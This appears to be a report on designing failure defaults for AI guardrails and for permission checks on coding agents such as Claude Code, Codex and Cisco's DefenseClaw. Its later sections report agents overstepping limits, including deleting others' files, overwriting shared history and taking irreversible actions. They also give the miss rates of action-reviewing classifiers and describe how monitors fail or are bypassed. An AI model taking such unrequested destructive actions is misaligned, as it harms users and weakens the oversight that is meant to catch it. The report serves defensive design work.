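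If the product lets messages through, it can scan them later:

1. It saves each unscreened message and answer in a queue.
2. When the guardrail recovers, the product sends it the queue at a limited rate, so that new messages still get checked first.
3. Staff or an automatic rule act on anything the guardrail flags.
4. The product deletes the saved copies that nobody needs.

Clearing the queue can take much longer than the outage. If the guardrail can handle 20% more than its normal traffic, the backlog from a 43-minute outage takes about 3.6 hours to clear (43 ÷ 0.2 = 215 minutes). A warning that late may not help someone who was in danger. Scanning messages later also requires the company to store private messages, which some customers' contracts forbid.

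### Failure defaults for a health chatbot

A company can choose different defaults for different categories. For example, a hospital might run a chatbot that explains symptoms and medicines and can look up appointments. The chatbot receives 100,000 messages a day and has a separate filter for each of four categories.

When the self-harm filter is down, the chatbot can't identify which messages are about self-harm, so the failure default for that category applies to every message, even a question about hay fever. That default therefore has to be tolerable for everyone.

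| Filter that is down | Severity of a miss | Can the hospital undo it? | Need for an answer | Failure default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | Possible death | No | Urgent | Use a sensitive backup classifier and show crisis contacts with every answer |
| Weapons | Possibly many deaths | No | Almost none for weapons requests, high for other messages | Show approved health pages instead of the model's answers |
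| Personal data | Exposure of a patient's records | Rarely | Usually can wait | Switch off appointment lookup and mask obvious personal details |
| Off-topic talk | A wasted answer | No need | Low | Let messages through and count them |

When a conversation involves self-harm, an error message and an unchecked answer are both unsafe. The backup classifier can use a low threshold, as with California's crisis notices, because a flagged message only triggers a prepared reply with a crisis contact.

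Failing closed on weapons would shut down the whole chatbot. About 3,000 messages arrive during a 43-minute outage. If 1 in 200 is about self-harm and one in a million is a request for help with a weapon, the shutdown would block 15 messages from people in distress and an expected 0.003 weapons requests. *Securing the Agentic AI Frontier* calls a fail-closed posture "no longer optional", but this is the opinion of Palo Alto Networks, which sells guardrails.

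Approved pages avoid most of this conflict. Patients can still read about antibiotics, and the leaflets hospital staff wrote don't contain weapon instructions. But the pages won't answer unusual questions, and a general assistant would have no such library.

The greatest danger with personal data is that the chatbot shows one patient's appointment to another, so the hospital switches off the appointment lookup and asks patients to phone. Patients also type in their own details, and a simple local program can mask phone numbers and email addresses by their format, though it will miss many names. Off-topic requests need no such precautions, because answering a few questions about recipes does the hospital little harm.

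These separate defaults are useful only if the filters can fail separately. If one service performs all four checks, then whenever it is down the hospital needs the strictest combination of defaults, which is approved pages, crisis contacts and no lookup.

Databricks' gateway makes the choice harder because its ready-made "unsafe content" guardrail covers both self-harm and weapons, and every enforced guardrail fails closed. A broken off-topic check would therefore block a question about chest pain. In "Log" mode, the check would let messages through when it fails, but it would also never block off-topic ones. However, the error includes the failed guardrail's name, so the hospital's own program can use it to show the right crisis contact or health page.

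### Testing the failure before launch

Companies often start a new guardrail in detect-only mode to measure false alarms. Lortz's *How to safeguard AI workloads with Unity Gateway Guardrails* recommends this for Databricks customers with live traffic. However, a Databricks guardrail in Log mode lets messages through silently when it fails. If 1% of checks time out during the trial, users notice nothing, but once the company turns on blocking, the gateway will refuse messages whose checks time out. The company should therefore count failed checks as well as alarms. Databricks can log each call to the evaluator with its status and response time, under the same identifier as the user's request.

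A test should also confirm which guardrail acted, because a block by one can hide the failure of another. In Lortz's demonstration, the guardrail against jailbreaks blocked a request to disparage a competitor, but the custom rule about competitors wasn't working. Two smaller evaluator models still didn't enforce that rule reliably after the team rewrote the instructions.

Before launch, the company should break the guardrail on purpose, in several ways:

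| Simulated failure | What to check |
|---|---|
| The guardrail refuses connections | The product uses its backup plan at once |
| The guardrail accepts messages but never replies | The time limit works and other users don't have to wait |
| The reply is unreadable | The product doesn't treat it as "harmless" |
| The key has expired or the quota has run out | The product responds as the company intended |
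| The guardrail and its backup both fail | The last-resort default works |
| The guardrail recovers | The product returns to normal without help |

The second test is easy to forget because switching off a server usually produces an immediate error. Yet roughly a quarter of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied were timeouts in the software that runs the models. Google recommends testing with services that never respond. It also recommends trying some failures on a small part of live traffic, because artificial tests can miss real limits. If a guardrail fails open, using test accounts is safer than exposing real users to unchecked answers.

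### Alerts and the person in charge of the switch

After launch, the most useful number to watch is the count of unscreened messages, calculated as messages answered minus checks completed. This count includes messages that never reached the guardrail. If 0.1% of the hospital's checks fail at random, about four messages an hour go unscreened. An alert set at 20 an hour would rarely go off by chance, but in a complete outage with a fail-open default it would go off after about 17 seconds. The hospital should also count refusals caused by failed checks, because a fail-closed product could become useless by refusing every message while its unscreened count stayed at zero.

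Ranganathan and colleagues report that automatic monitoring detected about 74% of the incidents. The other source of reports they describe is customer complaints, but users rarely report a guardrail that fails open. The company can therefore also send the guardrail a known harmful test message every minute and raise an alarm if the guardrail doesn't flag it. This would reveal a guardrail that returns "harmless" for everything, which the count of unscreened messages would miss.

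Someone also needs authority to override the automatic settings. Both Microsoft and AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* recommend letting administrators force a breaker open or closed. In Google's June outage, engineers could switch off the faulty check because they had already built a "red button" for it, according to the report that Ventrata reproduces. In November 2025, Cloudflare's customers couldn't log in to change their settings, so a guardrail's switch should work even when the guardrail, its cloud region and the usual login page are down.

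The company should name one person who decides when to use the switch, and a deputy for nights and holidays. Otherwise, the engineer on duty may feel pressure to restore service by letting everything through, without knowing what the filter was meant to stop. The owner should record the reason for each override and set it to expire after an hour unless someone renews it, so that a temporary bypass doesn't stay in place for months.

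## Guardrails on the actions of AI agents

When an agent proposes to delete a file, send a payment or run a command, a guardrail can check the action before it happens. Wrongly allowing or denying an action can do more damage than the same error in a conversation, because an allowed action may be impossible to undo and a denied one may leave a task half done. Massacci's warning that denying control isn't always safe applies directly to the second case.

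### A database migration stopped between two steps

Suppose an online shop wants to rename a column in its customer database from "address" to "shipping_address". It gives the job to a coding agent, which plans two steps:

1. Rename the column in the live database.
2. Release a new version of the website that looks for the new name.

The guardrail allows the first step and blocks the second. The old website is still running and queries a column that no longer exists, so every checkout fails. If the shop normally takes 200 orders an hour and the developer comes back after three hours, the shop has lost up to 600 orders.

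The effect on customers is the same whether the guardrail raised a false alarm, raised a correct one or timed out. Failing closed was safe before step 1, but between the steps it keeps the shop offline, while failing open would release an unchecked website. If the guardrail is down and fails closed, it would also stop the agent from changing the name back.

The shop can avoid this by checking the whole plan before step 1, while stopping is still harmless. It can also choose steps that leave the shop working at every point. The agent would add the new column, keep both columns up to date, release the new website and delete the old column last. Only the last step deletes data, and it can wait days for a person's approval.

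### What Claude Code does without asking

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has several permission modes, which Anthropic describes in its documentation. The table leaves out some exceptions.

| Mode | What runs without a check | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files and other read-only actions | The user decides |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file changes in the project folder | The user decides |
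| Plan | Research for a plan | Edits wait until the user approves the plan |
| Auto | Read-only actions and edits in the project folder | A classifier decides |
| Don't ask | Read-only actions and whatever the user approved in advance | Claude Code denies them |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Claude Code still stops a few, such as deleting the home folder |

For sessions where a developer is present, auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026 and later on all plans. Organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health privacy law still start in manual mode.

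In auto mode, Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, except those broad enough to let the agent run any code. It then allows read-only actions and most project edits, because developers can review edits in their version history. Most other actions, such as shell commands and network requests, go to the classifier, and a few go straight to the user.

The classifier is a separate model that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also doesn't receive the results of earlier actions, which keeps hostile text in a web page away from it. But the classifier may lack the information needed to identify whose file or job the agent is about to delete.

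The default rules depend heavily on whether someone can undo the action and who owns the target. The classifier blocks mass deletion in cloud storage and irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, but lets Claude delete jobs it created in the same session. It also blocks production releases and migrations, so by default it would stop both steps of the shop's plan.

A user can lift many of these blocks by naming the specific action, but each approval covers only that action unless the user says otherwise. A developer who approves the column change but forgets to mention the website could therefore cause the half-finished migration.

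### After a denial or a missing verdict

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry instead of ending the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. In March 2026, Claude Code ended an unattended run when it reached either limit. Now the action stays blocked and the run continues.

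Claude Code mostly fails closed, but Anthropic has chosen different responses for different failures.

| What goes wrong | What Claude Code does |
|---|---|
| The classifier is unavailable or its reply is unreadable | Denies the action, while read-only work can continue |
| Anthropic's server, which can do the check instead, gives no verdict | Denies the action, and stops work after ten such responses in a row |
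| The conversation is too long for the classifier and Claude Code can't shorten it | Asks the user, if one is present |
| The classifier is unavailable to review a helper agent's finished work | Delivers the work with a note to verify it |
| The user doesn't answer a terminal prompt about deleting a critical folder | Denies the deletion after two minutes |

The review of a helper agent's work fails open, but it happens after the helper has acted, and the helper's individual actions have already gone through the usual checks. The two-minute limit covers the case where the user, who is also a check, doesn't answer.

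Retrying an action is riskier than retrying a check, because the action could run twice. An agent that pays invoices, for example, could pay a supplier twice. If the connection drops after Claude has completed part of a response, Claude Code therefore keeps the finished part and doesn't resend the request.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can also use a second model as a reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex reports a timeout separately from a denial, with a message to the agent that a timeout alone doesn't show the action is unsafe. Otherwise, the agent might abandon a good plan.

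### How often the checkers are wrong

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about whatever the first flagged. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026, when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
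|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

With a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, an agent that takes 100 actions has about a 33% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise Claude to overwrite the shared history. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

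An independent test found much higher error rates on vague requests. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 tasks, such as deleting old files or restarting services. One request was to delete old experiment files, but it didn't say to delete only the user's own. The researchers later added a sentence to each request stating the limits, and had the permission checkers judge the same actions again.

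| Product | Forbidden actions allowed | Permitted actions blocked | Forbidden actions allowed, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% | 2% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20–26% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% | 2% |

The table isn't a fair ranking, because each checker judged its own agent's actions. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so a careful person might have approved them too. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions. Adding a sentence about what the agent may touch therefore reduces both misses and false alarms, which moving a threshold can't do.

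Yang and colleagues also showed how failing closed can make a checker look better than it is. When they replaced Claude Code's usual checking model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but Opus refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

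OpenAI's own results for Codex look far better than those in the table. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that the automatic reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent went too far. Those cases involved data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations, which are easier to recognise as dangerous than the deletion of a colleague's old files. OpenAI also used a different checking model.

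### Why asking a person is a weak default

Asking the user about every action is less cautious than it seems, because users approve almost everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they do object when they have something substantial to judge.

If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, with one clearly dangerous command in each session. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

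The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers might do better with their own data. The experiment also didn't measure how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked. Anthropic's data from real use is consistent with the experiment's result. Among sessions flagged for a safety review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

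People outside the software industry did better in a smaller study. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. The table shows what happened to those seven under three designs.

| Design | Unrequested actions blocked |
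|---|---|
| The participant decides on every action | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and refers the rest to the participant | 53.9% |
| The participant sets rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 39.6% |

Even with a prompt for every action, 12 of 34 participants let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet. But the participants overall stopped a much larger share of unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers did. They saw only 18 prompts, each in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unrequested, which would be unusual in real life.

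In the second design, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. Asking a person to review a correctly flagged action can therefore let it through. Setting rules in advance didn't help either, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

Prompts are also hard to judge if they show a command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do to their files.

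An agent makes better use of people's attention if it rarely asks for approval. In an example based on OpenAI's internal use of Codex, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and networks the agent can reach. A reviewing model checks the other 720 and denies seven. The agent finds a safer alternative for four of those and asks the user about the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

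The programmer Simon Willison trusts a sandbox more than an AI check because a sandbox's limits are deterministic. But a sandbox that lets an agent edit a project won't stop it from deleting a file there that the user wanted to keep. Sandboxes and AI checks therefore work best together. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

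### DefenseClaw's three failure settings

Cisco's DefenseClaw adds checks to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Small scripts called hooks send each prompt or proposed action to a gateway program, which returns a decision. Cisco's *Fail modes* explains three settings that are easy to confuse.

| Setting | What it covers | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `hook_fail_mode` | The gateway replies with a client error, unreadable data or no decision | Open |
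| `DEFENSECLAW_STRICT_AVAILABILITY` | The hook can't reach the gateway, or the gateway has a server error | Off, so the action continues |
| `DEFENSECLAW_FAIL_MODE` | The same failures as the first setting, but for one command-line session | Unset, so the first setting applies |

Cisco argues that disabling a developer's tool whenever the gateway restarts is worse than a brief gap in the checks. It considers a nonsensical reply more likely to be a configuration mistake that the operator should hear about, and says failing closed makes the mistake impossible to ignore. It still recommends failing open for most deployments, with a warning to the user and, for faulty replies, a log entry.

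Cisco recommends failing closed on both kinds of failure only for "regulated multi-tenant" systems, which serve several customers under strict rules. Its "strict" recommendation for a production system with a single customer blocks actions after a faulty reply but lets them continue unchecked if the gateway is down.

An older setting, also called `fail_mode`, defaults to "closed", but the hooks ignore it. An administrator could therefore see "closed" in the configuration file while the product fails open.

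Cisco's recommendations depend on where the agent runs, and guardrails on developers' laptops and build servers fail open. This suits an agent that edits code under version control, but it suits the shop's agent less well, because an agent on a laptop with the password to the live database can do as much damage as one on a production server. The systems and data an agent can access are a better basis for choosing the default than the machine it runs on.

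### Checks before, during and after an action

By default, OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, runs guardrails on the user's input at the same time as the agent. OpenAI notes that the agent may therefore have already used tools when a guardrail detects a problem.

| Check | When it runs | Can it prevent the action? |
|---|---|---|
| Input guardrail, default setting | Alongside the first agent | Only if it finishes first |
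| Input guardrail, blocking setting | Before the first agent starts | Yes |
| Tool guardrail on the tool's input | Before each call to that tool | Yes |
| Tool guardrail on the tool's output | After each call to that tool | No, but it can withhold the result from the agent |
| Output guardrail | After the last agent finishes | No |
| Human approval | Before the tool runs | Yes |

Suppose an input check runs in parallel with the agent and takes half a second, but the agent cancels a customer's order after 0.4 seconds. The check can still stop the agent, but the order has already been cancelled. Running checks in parallel saves time and does little harm when the agent only writes text, so developers who later give the agent tools should revisit the default.

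Tool guardrails cover the functions that developers write themselves, but not the SDK's built-in tools for running shell commands and changing files, which need approvals or a sandbox. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends putting a check next to the tool that has the side effect, because input and output guardrails cover only the first and last agents in a chain.

If a tool needs human approval, the SDK pauses the run, and the developer's program can save the run's state and resume it later. Conditions outside the run can change during the pause. If the shop's developer approves the website release two days later, the agent should check that the database hasn't changed before going ahead. For authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends failing closed if the review times out or becomes unavailable.

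### Choosing a default by what can be undone

The threshold rule shows why reversibility matters. Suppose blocking a harmless deletion wastes 5 minutes of a developer's time. Restoring a wrongly deleted folder takes 10 minutes if a backup exists, but recreating the work without one takes 100 hours.

| | Cost of a wrong deletion | Block if the chance that it is wrong exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| With a backup | 10 minutes | 33% |
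| Without a backup | 6,000 minutes | 0.08% |

If there is a 1% chance that the user doesn't want the deletion, the guardrail should allow it when the data is backed up and block it or ask when it isn't. Making a backup can therefore prevent more interruptions than improving the classifier. A wrong denial can also do much more harm once a migration is under way than before it starts.

The same reasoning applies when the guardrail returns no verdict. An agent can keep editing files it can restore, but it should wait before sending a payment. Few actions would have to wait, since most agent actions are low-risk and reversible, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, which summarises Anthropic's usage research.

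However, the guardrail has to identify which actions are irreversible. OpenAI's Codex asks for approval before using any tool that an outside app's developer has labelled destructive, which works only if the labels are correct. Yan tested a model that assigned such labels from the tools' descriptions. In a simulation where users had banned one type of action, the system failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

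Interviews and surveys of developers suggest similar remedies. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that permission prompts should show whether the user could recover from the action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) recommends that agents offer checkpoints and ways to undo both code changes and other actions. It also found that only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did. Without a log, the shop's developer would have to work out from the database which steps the agent had finished before deciding whether to complete the migration or reverse it.
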